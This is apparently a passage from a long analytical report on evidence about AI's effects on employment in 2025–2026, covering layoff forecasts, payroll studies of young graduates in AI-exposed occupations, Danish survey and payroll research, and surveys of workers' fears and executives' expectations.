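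The distinction matters for forecasting because a company won't need to rehire if AI is doing the work of the people who left, but it may hire again when spending slows if it dismissed them to pay for data centers and the work still needs doing. Spending on AI also creates jobs elsewhere. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has grown by 319,000 more than normal since 2022, which is about 50% more than the number of layoffs companies have blamed on AI. The two figures aren't really comparable, though, because the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished and the layoff count leaves out positions that companies never filled.

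### Amodei's warning and Shumer's essay

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. That range runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

At the early end he was wrong, since unemployment stood at 4.0 percent in November 2026. To reach even 10 percent by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 10 million in 42 months:

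(10% − 4%) × 170 million ÷ 42 ≈ 240,000 more unemployed people every month.

This increase is net of people who find new jobs. Employers attributed about 13,000 cuts a month to AI in 2026, so the pace would have to rise enormously. It could, because AI is improving quickly and the forecast has more than three years left. The first part of the warning will be harder to score than the second, because the government publishes no count of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so no outcome would prove him strictly wrong, and a forecaster can't do much with the warning unless Amodei also gives a probability.

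According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amodei has since put more emphasis on a reason for optimism, the Jevons paradox. It is named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In Amodei's version, if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone can spend their time on the remaining 10 percent. This is close to what happened to American radiologists.

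The most widely read practitioner anecdote of early 2026 was *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published in February. It drew tens of millions of views. Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He would describe the software he wanted, leave his computer for several hours and come back to find it finished. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a new virus and most were not. He argued that workers in law, finance, medicine and other fields were about to go through what programmers had just experienced. He mentioned Amodei's forecast and added that many people in the industry considered it conservative.

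Shumer's essay combines a report with a forecast, and the report deserves much more weight. His account of his own work is credible, because coding agents had improved a great deal. Companies' own records showed much smaller gains than his story suggests, but he was building new software, where AI helps most. When he turned to lawyers and accountants, he was no longer describing work he knew, and he was predicting how employers would respond to what AI can do. His comparison with the pandemic also implied that the effects would come quickly. US unemployment was above 13 percent three months after February 2020, but it did not rise in the nine months after Shumer's essay.

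His essay could still prove right about the next few years, since he also gave a range of one to five years. But many readers took it as a warning about 2026, and those who expected mass layoffs that year were wrong.

### Is the wave waiting for a recession?

Goldman's economists agree that 2026 "began with fears of a looming AI-driven layoff wave" and that layoffs then stayed historically low, but they think the wave is late. In their 2027 outlook, they expect employers to keep hiring and firing few people for one more year, and AI to start displacing more workers in the years after that.

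They argue that employers put off this kind of change until a recession forces it on them. The evidence comes from routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Computers and other machines could do more and more of this work from the 1980s onward, but the share of Americans doing it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 rather than declining smoothly, and it did not recover afterwards. The drops were especially sharp when the recession followed a productivity boom, according to Goldman.

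This pattern has a sensible explanation. When orders are growing, a manager who finds that software can do a clerk's work has little reason to dismiss the clerk, which is unpleasant, because there is plenty of other work to do. In a recession the manager has to cut someone, and when orders return, the company buys software instead of hiring. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists less flattering reasons why managers keep people they don't need, such as having someone to boss around or to share the blame when things go wrong. Hanania thinks habits like these limit how far AI can change the economy at all. But companies would find it harder to afford unneeded staff in a recession, so his list also fits Goldman's argument.

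Four recessions are not many, however, and they differed greatly. Many machine operators work in manufacturing, which shrinks in most recessions regardless of technology, and some of their jobs went to China after 2001. Telephone operators are a counterexample, because most of their jobs in a city disappeared as soon as it got automatic switching, whether or not the economy was weak. But the telephone company switched a whole city at once, while office workers adopt AI one task at a time, so Goldman's pattern may still be the better guide for AI.

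AI also may not affect the same kind of jobs. Today's AI systems are good at writing, analysis and programming, which economists did not class as routine in any of those four recessions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects jobs like these to change rather than disappear, with a smaller core of tasks and more time spent checking and supervising. If he is right, some of these workers will lose their jobs in a recession, but employers will hire them back afterwards.

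Joseph Briggs, one of the Goldman economists, estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could be displaced over the whole transition, or roughly 14 million people out of about 160 million on payrolls. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be 120,000 a month, less than 8 percent of current monthly layoffs. Displacement at that rate would be miserable for the people involved but hard to see in the monthly figures. It would be easy to see if the same 14 million people were displaced during two recessions instead.

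The low number of layoffs in 2026, while the economy was growing, is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would cause mass unemployment by now. It is only weak evidence against Goldman's argument, because its economists would also expect few layoffs in a boom. Their view is therefore hard to refute for now. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July through September, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and Goldman forecasts growth of 2.4 percent in 2027, with no recession.

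When a recession comes, employers will probably name AI more often when they cut jobs, and unemployment will rise whether or not AI contributes. The layoffs alone will therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect. Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI will be more useful, because it can show whether the most exposed ones lose more jobs than they did in earlier recessions and whether those jobs are still missing two or three years into the recovery.

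## Young graduates and the slowdown in white-collar hiring

Unemployment among new US college graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to show that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the rest. Graduates who say that entry-level office jobs have become scarce are therefore mostly right, but economists still disagree about how much of the scarcity AI has caused.

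### When the reports and the data appeared

The first complaints are hard to date because some graduates struggle to find work every year. The best-known articles connecting the problem to AI came out in spring 2025. On April 30, *The Atlantic* published Derek Thompson's "Something Alarming is Happening to the Job Market". A month later, Kevin Roose suggested in the *New York Times* that an "AI job apocalypse" might already have arrived for some recent graduates.

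| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts to raise interest rates |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| After 2022 | Hiring of young people in exposed occupations falls behind hiring of other young people |
| January 2024 | The United States has fewer software developers than six years earlier |
| April and May 2025 | *The Atlantic* and the *New York Times* publish their articles |
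| August 2025 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish the first version of their study |
| April 2026 | A Census Bureau paper finds less hiring of young workers in government records |

The articles appeared about four months before the payroll study but roughly two years after the gap in hiring opened. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, had already published the figure for software developers in 2024. That figure covers developers of all ages, so it could not show that beginners had the most trouble.

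### What the payroll records show

ADP runs payrolls for companies that employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records from companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task is to language models.

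Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall compares the first group with where it would be if it had kept pace:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19 percent.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent overall, so the study found no widespread displacement.

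The headline figure has risen with each version of the study, from 13 percent in the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to 16 percent three months later, in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), and 19 percent in the latest version. But the first two figures were calculated differently. By the current method, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months, not the six points between the first and latest published figures.

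The older calculation compared jobs within the same company, separately for each age group. If a company loses a big customer and hires fewer people for every kind of job, this comparison removes the effect, because exposed and less exposed jobs shrink together. The within-company estimates still point to a decline for young workers and almost no change for older ones, but they have become more sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data. The 19 percent figure needs no statistical model, but it doesn't remove the effects of a company's other problems.

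The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, with a drop at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Pay has changed little. Starting salaries for new hires show no obvious relationship with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The study's best evidence that AI plays a part comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic classifies requests by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks, but not in those where they mostly work with the AI. In occupations one standard deviation higher in the first kind of use, employment was about 10 percent lower at ages 22 to 25, 4 percent lower at 26 to 30 and less than 1 percent lower above 50. Higher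 interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but outsourcing might, because a task that someone can hand to Claude with written instructions is often one that a company could hand to a contractor abroad.

### The Yale Budget Lab's stable occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Its researchers measured how the share of workers in each occupation had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should have fewer workers. Instead, they found a broadly stable labor market.

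The two findings are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among them is therefore at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1 percent of all jobs,

spread over hundreds of occupations. The occupational mix also combines all ages, so an occupation that hires fewer beginners and keeps more of its experienced workers looks unchanged. Yale's result is good evidence against an economy-wide upheaval by mid-2025, but it says little about whether a new graduate could find a job in marketing.

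### Which other explanations survive

Several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether some of them explained the gap between occupations by checking whether it shrank after accounting for other differences. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth, at companies with records since 2018.

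| What the comparison accounts for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Higher interest rates are the most common rival explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT came out. Accounting for them barely changes the gap. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group more. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what higher rates did to software startups or consulting firms.

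The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. According to two papers cited by SIEPR, hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate increase but before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR also notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues included more controls, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. By then AI was more capable and more companies used it, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

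Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. In the ADP records, young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, but lost all of that gain by November 2022. A correction for earlier hiring alone should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years and took the gap about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. Pandemic hiring therefore explains the decline up to late 2022 much better than the decline since.

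Also in 2022, a US tax change stopped companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they incurred it, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Some young programmers may have lost jobs as a result, but the tax change can't explain the wider pattern, because the gap is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology companies. Employment has also fallen among young customer service representatives, for example.

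Outsourcing and remote work are harder to dismiss. Companies that got used to remote staff may have found it easier to hire abroad, and young people learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records and still found a link with AI. Exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Outsourcing could be part of the explanation, but the ADP study makes it unlikely to be all of it.

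Education is the biggest problem for the study. Accounting for it halves the gap, and the remainder is only weakly significant. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. Anything else that hurt young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. On the other hand, AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. If that is why employers want fewer graduates, accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment for education as the ends of a range.

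A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), avoids part of this problem by sorting new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. Everyone in the sample has a degree, so differences between graduates and other workers can't explain the results. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed graduates, and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. This shift also helps explain why starting salaries in the ADP records hardly changed. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but ends up working in a shop earns less, even if analysts' pay hasn't changed. Majors differ in other ways, though, and a slump in technology hiring would hurt computer science graduates with or without AI.

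The ADP companies may not be typical. They are larger than average, and few have under ten employees. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records. It was only 2.2 points, and not clearly different from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. So the payroll study is a good guide to the office jobs that graduates complain about, but a forecaster should not apply its 19 percent to all young workers in exposed jobs.

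### White-collar jobs in late 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

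That caution is important because the estimate extends an old trend. The trend implies 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million. If growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole gap. A slowdown of that size is easy to imagine, since the US labor force shrank by a million people over the past year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The drop of 700,000 is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a trend.

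RAISE US also has some stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. This is a reason to look closely at the report's explanation of the job count, though not to reject the count itself, which anyone can check.

One of its findings does point toward AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The drop is modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of an industry's postings, their share would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 percent.

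Goldman Sachs sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, Lichtenberg reports. In August its economists described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October they thought the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Industries that use more AI have had higher unemployment and, excluding manufacturing, weaker job growth. The relationship is statistically significant, but industries that adopt AI quickly, such as publishing and computing, also had other troubles in these years.

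Goldman estimated that, as of June, AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Even if the loss had been that large every month since April 2023, it would total fewer than half a million jobs, less than a third of the 1.5 million.

Unemployment among young technology workers has also risen and is now higher than among technology workers in general. Young people have higher unemployment than older people in most fields, so the rise is more informative than the gap. But SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations, though many of those jobs may be for experienced people.

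The loss of 6,000 jobs in November is poor evidence about AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government lost 12,000, Rainey reports, and restaurants and hotels have little exposure to AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. The month before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had listed professional and business services among the industries that added jobs. Economists also disagree about how to read the November figure. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics argued that employers can't add many workers when most people who want a job have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and little firing. Both could be right, since such an economy can keep most people employed while making it hard to find a first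 job.

### Why applicants notice first

A fall in hiring affects applicants at once but changes the number of jobs slowly. Imagine an occupation with 100,000 junior workers, in which 4 percent leave each month and employers hire 4,000 people to replace them. Employers then cut hiring by a quarter, to 3,000 a month:

- In the first month, applicants find a quarter fewer openings, while employment falls by only 1 percent.
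- After a year, employment is down by about 10 percent, to roughly 90,000.
- Nobody has lost a job, so the layoff count is still zero.

The loss of 1,000 jobs in the first month would also be too small to notice next to the revisions to the national payroll count, which recently lowered the September and October figures by a combined 78,000.

Unemployment figures miss many of these people as well. A graduate who has never held a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits. One who takes shifts in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work and goes to graduate school isn't counted in the labor force. Freelancers who lose clients are hard to see in official statistics for similar reasons.

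Applicants can misread the job market, though, because the number of rejections they get depends on how many people apply as well as on how many jobs there are. AI makes it easy to send out hundreds of applications, so rejections could multiply even if employers hired as many people as before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can also lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling. A recruiter who knows how many people a company hired this year and last can therefore provide better evidence about hiring than an applicant who knows only how many rejections they received.

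### Were the reports early, and were they right?

The graduates were right that entry-level office work had become harder to get, but "apocalypse" was too strong a word. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the ADP companies fell by only about 2 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, because growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the losses. Still, the reports of spring 2025 came before economists had compared young and experienced workers in exposed jobs, and a forecaster who took those reports seriously would have expected the gap that the payroll study found that August.

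Graduates' accounts are much weaker evidence about the cause. Employers rarely tell applicants why they hired fewer people, and by 2025 a rejected graduate had read plenty of articles blaming AI. Most would probably have blamed it even if high interest rates had been the reason, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Managers who told the Fed's Beige Book that they had used AI to avoid filling jobs are better evidence, because they made the decision. Together with the age pattern in the payroll records, their reports make it likely that AI caused part of the widening since 2024. It probably had little to do with the decline before that.

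Fewer students are now enrolling in computer science, though economists still disagree about the job market. The decline is evidence of what students believe about their job prospects, and they may be overreacting, as the people who avoided radiology after Hinton's forecast did. It will also make later data harder to interpret, because when these smaller classes graduate around 2030, there will be fewer young programmers whatever the demand for them. Starting pay will then be a useful check, since it should rise if employers are short of applicants and stagnate if AI is doing the work.

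## Workers' and executives' answers against payroll records

Researchers in Denmark asked thousands of workers about AI and checked the answers against payroll records. The workers said that AI saved them a little time and left their pay unchanged, and the records also show no change in pay. American workers estimated, on average, a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years, which is far above anything in the data so far.

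### Danish workers' time savings and pay

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, marketing professionals, office clerks and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. That is a good response rate compared with the roughly 2 percent in METR's survey of technical workers. The researchers also offered larger prizes to a random subset of those invited. The largest prize raised the share of complete responses from 20 to 23 percent, and the answers hardly changed. This suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people eager to talk about AI, though it can't show how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

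Respondents reported how often they used a chatbot and roughly how much time it saved on days when they used it. The researchers combined the two answers:

share of work time saved = minutes saved per day of use × share of workdays with use ÷ 480,

where 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. For example, they counted someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved 15 to 60 minutes as saving 37.5 minutes on one day in five, or 1.6 percent of work time. The average among users was 3 percent. Teachers saved 0.7 percent and marketing professionals 6.1 percent.

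Humlum and Vestergaard noted in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the first version of their study, that trials in some of these occupations have often found gains above 15 percent. The two figures are closer than they look, because a worker who saves 15 percent of the time on a fifth of the job saves 3 percent overall. Researchers have also tended to run trials in the occupations where AI helps most.

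The average also hides large differences between workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and the 9 percent who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. A reporter can therefore easily find people who sincerely describe saving a fifth of a full-time week or more, even though more than half of American workers don't use AI regularly.

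To see whether the savings had affected pay, Humlum and Vestergaard linked the Danish answers to monthly payroll records through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and about 4 percent more if it didn't, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers compared changes in earnings and hours since then, the differences between users and non-users were close to zero. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

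This is precise enough to rule out that employers passed on the whole 3 percent time saving as higher pay, but not to distinguish passing on a third of it from passing on none. Earnings also didn't rise measurably among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour per day of use. Results for each occupation were similar, though much less precise.

Workers already knew that their pay had not changed. When the researchers asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7 percent of users said no. The workers did not claim to be earning more, and a reader would have been wrong to infer it from their time savings.

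The payroll records can't show whether workers saved the time they reported. Among users who reported a saving, 85 percent said they had used the time for other tasks, which would leave their recorded hours unchanged. The researchers had no financial data on firms after 2022, so they couldn't check whether output had risen. Workers can also be wrong about whether AI saves them any time, as they were in METR's first trial, so the true average saving in Denmark could be well below 3 percent.

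### Later Danish records

The first version of the study used records through June 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. The estimates stayed close to zero with six more months of data, although the revised study rules out only effects larger than 2 percent.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 has declined in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found it had in US payroll records. But young workers' share of employment fell no faster at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that this encouragement could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point decline in that share, or about a quarter.

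Comparing workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't may understate AI's role. An employer in either group can stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work soon. Many people in the second group used chatbots anyway. Encouragement raised the share of users by only 36 percentage points, so the effect of going from no users to all users could be almost three times the measured difference between the groups.

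Economists at Denmark's central bank found a clear effect in records that run about a year longer. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with its earlier trend. Relative to firms that had not adopted AI, employment at these firms was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The shortfall was 25 percent in exposed occupations and 7 percent in others, and wages were unaffected.

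Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adoption may not have caused the whole gap. A firm that grew unusually fast before 2023 would tend to fall behind its own trend later, with or without AI. But that would not obviously explain why the shortfall was so much larger in exposed occupations.

The two Danish studies can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in 2024, when the gap was smaller, and their method probably gives more weight to large workplaces, where Bonin and colleagues also found no effect. A forecaster who concluded from Humlum and Vestergaard's study that AI was not changing pay or total employment in Denmark would still be right, but would have been unprepared for the fall in hiring at small firms.

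### How likely American workers think they are to lose their jobs

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 people in the United States between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They asked respondents how likely they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to lose their jobs to generative AI in the next two years. The average was 20 percent among all workers and 25 percent among those who used AI at work. They put this question to people who didn't use AI at work only in the March 2026 survey, so the 20 percent average is based on far fewer than 25,100 answers. That survey also left out anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

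Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. Among people who used AI at work, 40 percent put the risk below 5 percent, and 10 percent put it above 50 percent.

Workers are much better at predicting job loss for any reason. In 2024 the New York Fed asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job in the next year. Hartley and colleagues report that the average answer was 13 percent and the actual rate was about 16 percent. Elsewhere they put the average answer at 16 to 18 percent, which is also close.

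Workers' answers about AI are hard to reconcile with their answers about job loss overall. A 13 percent chance of losing a job each year adds up to 1 − 0.87², or about 24 percent, over two years. If workers also expect a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI over those two years, AI would have to cause more than four-fifths of all the job losses they expect. The answers come from different surveys and need not fit together exactly, but people probably give higher numbers when a question names one frightening cause.

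An average of 20 percent would be accurate only if a fifth of workers lost their jobs to AI within two years. With about 160 million people on US payrolls, that would be 32 million people, or 1.3 million a month. Employers currently lay off about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons.

Workers may predict ordinary job loss well because they have seen colleagues laid off and know how their employer behaves in a bad year. Few have comparable experience with AI, but it is too early to check their AI forecasts. The earliest were made in 2025, and the two-year forecasts made in March 2026 run until March 2028.

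### Job postings and layoffs in exposed occupations

Hartley and colleagues also tested whether exposed occupations had already done worse than others since ChatGPT's release. In simplified form, their equation was

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + *β* × exposure × after + error,

where "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. As in the studies of freelancers, this removes lasting differences between groups and changes that affected all of them equally. *β* measures whether more exposed occupations changed more.

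To make *β* easier to interpret, they converted exposure into the share of workers expected to use AI. They didn't use the actual share because a company in trouble may push its staff to use AI, which would make AI look like the cause of the trouble. The table shows the estimated effect of a ten-point increase in the expected share.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Data end |
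|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | −8% to +3% | February 2025 |
| Workers becoming unemployed each month | +0.14 points | −0.10 to +0.37 | November 2025 |
| Workers leaving the labor force each month | +0.03 points | −0.11 to +0.17 | November 2025 |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears have not come true, and the results are evidence against a collapse in exposed occupations. But the test for job loss can't exclude an extra 0.37 percentage points of workers moving from a job to unemployment each month. About 1.1 percent do so in a typical month, so that would be an increase of a third, and over two years it would add up to about 9 percent of workers. An effect that large is unlikely because layoffs are near their record low.

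In another test, the researchers did find a large effect: a ten-point increase in expected AI use went with 11 percent fewer postings. This test used Anthropic's exposure scores, which rely mostly on how people actually use AI. The researchers distrust the result because companies that were already cutting back may have used AI the most. The objection is reasonable, but actual use is also better evidence of where AI is useful, so the result deserves some weight. The postings data also stop in February 2025, before most programmers had adopted coding agents.

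### Why heavier users worry more

People who use AI more tend to think they are more likely to lose their jobs to it. Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation with similar age, sex, race and education, and found that each additional ten hours of AI use a week went with a 3.2 percentage point higher expected chance of losing their job to AI. Heavy users might know something that official statistics don't show yet, or they might have seen AI do several of their tasks and wrongly concluded that it could replace them.

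The researchers favor a version of the first explanation, in which people learn from using AI how much of their work it can do. Some evidence supports this. Workers in more exposed occupations put the risk at 21 percent, compared with 16 percent in less exposed ones, so perceived risk at least rises with exposure. People whose fear was above the median were also more likely to use AI for programming and designing technology, where they could watch it do central parts of their job. In US payroll records, young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, so people who use AI this way may be seeing the start of a real change.

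Other details don't fit this explanation well. The largest difference was in writing, where 49 percent of the less fearful workers used AI, compared with 34 percent of the more fearful. If workers were learning where AI replaces people, those who use it for writing should probably worry more, since freelance writers lost more work than freelance programmers did. The more fearful workers were also more likely to say they used AI for equipment maintenance, most of which a chatbot can't do. Some respondents may have ticked boxes and entered high numbers carelessly, despite the survey's attention checks, and that alone could make heavy use appear to be linked to fear.

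Fear could also lead workers to use AI more. A worried employee may practice with it to keep up, and a company planning cuts may press its staff to use it.

The relationship is also small. Twenty more hours of AI use a week would go with a perceived risk only about six points higher, while people who don't use AI at work already put their risk at 18 percent. Most of the fear must therefore come from something other than using AI on the job, such as news coverage or what employers and colleagues say.

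The Danish records offer a partial test. Daily chatbot users had no measurable loss of earnings by the end of 2024. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, though this may be because people who had just changed occupation found chatbots more useful. The users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. The survey included only people who had a job in mid-2024, so it missed those who had lost theirs and not found another in these occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also tracked everyone employed at the workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

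Heavy users have probably learned something true about which tasks AI can do, but are guessing about its effect on jobs. A programmer who watches an agent finish a day's work in an hour has good reason to think AI can write code. But that would worry the programmer whether or not the employer planned to dismiss anyone, so the fear is weak evidence about layoffs. Hartley and colleagues say their data can't settle the question. Following the same people over time could help. If heavy users later lose their jobs more often than light users in the same occupation, their fear will seem much better informed.

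### What executives report and expect

Executives know more than their staff about hiring plans. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the first version of the paper, over 80 percent of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. In the revised version, the share is nine in ten.

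This contrasts sharply with layoff announcements, in which employers attributed about a fifth of their 2026 job cuts to AI. But both figures could be accurate, because most firms never announce layoffs.

Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives predicted AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent, over the next three years. The three numbers are consistent, because producing 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer people means about 1.5 percent more output per person. NDTV reports that the employment forecast amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

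In a separate survey by the researchers, employees predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. That is very hard to reconcile with another survey, in which American workers put their chance of losing their own job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average. The two surveys had different respondents, but the wording probably matters too. People are more likely to think about growth when asked about their firm's total employment than when asked about losing their own job to AI. A forecaster who had seen only one of the surveys would get a badly distorted idea of what workers believe.

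In the United States, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. They measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. First, they asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. Executives at small firms said about 1.7 percent in 2025, and those at large firms about 2.1 percent. Second, they asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated

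implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI.

This gave an average of 0.6 percent, about a third of what the executives had said directly. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably exists because firms need time to turn faster work and better products into sales. They point out that the direct answers for 2025 were close to the 1.8 percent gain implied by executives' expectations for 2026. But those expectations could also be too optimistic, so the match doesn't confirm the explanation. Executives may also be counting time saved on tasks, such as an hour on a report, even when nobody needed the work sooner.

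Both productivity figures come from the executives' opinions about what AI caused, not from company accounts. The gap is therefore between two self-reports, and the true effect could be smaller than either.

The executives' forecast for jobs in 2026 is easier to compare with other evidence. They expected AI to reduce US employment by almost 0.4 percent, or about 500,000 jobs, with a confidence interval from about 260,000 to 740,000. Large firms expected to cut jobs, while small ones expected to add a few. Goldman Sachs's June estimate of 11,000 lost jobs a month amounts to about 130,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the executives' figure. The executives probably overestimated how much AI would reduce employment in 2026, although Goldman's estimate covers only the most affected industries and no official count exists.

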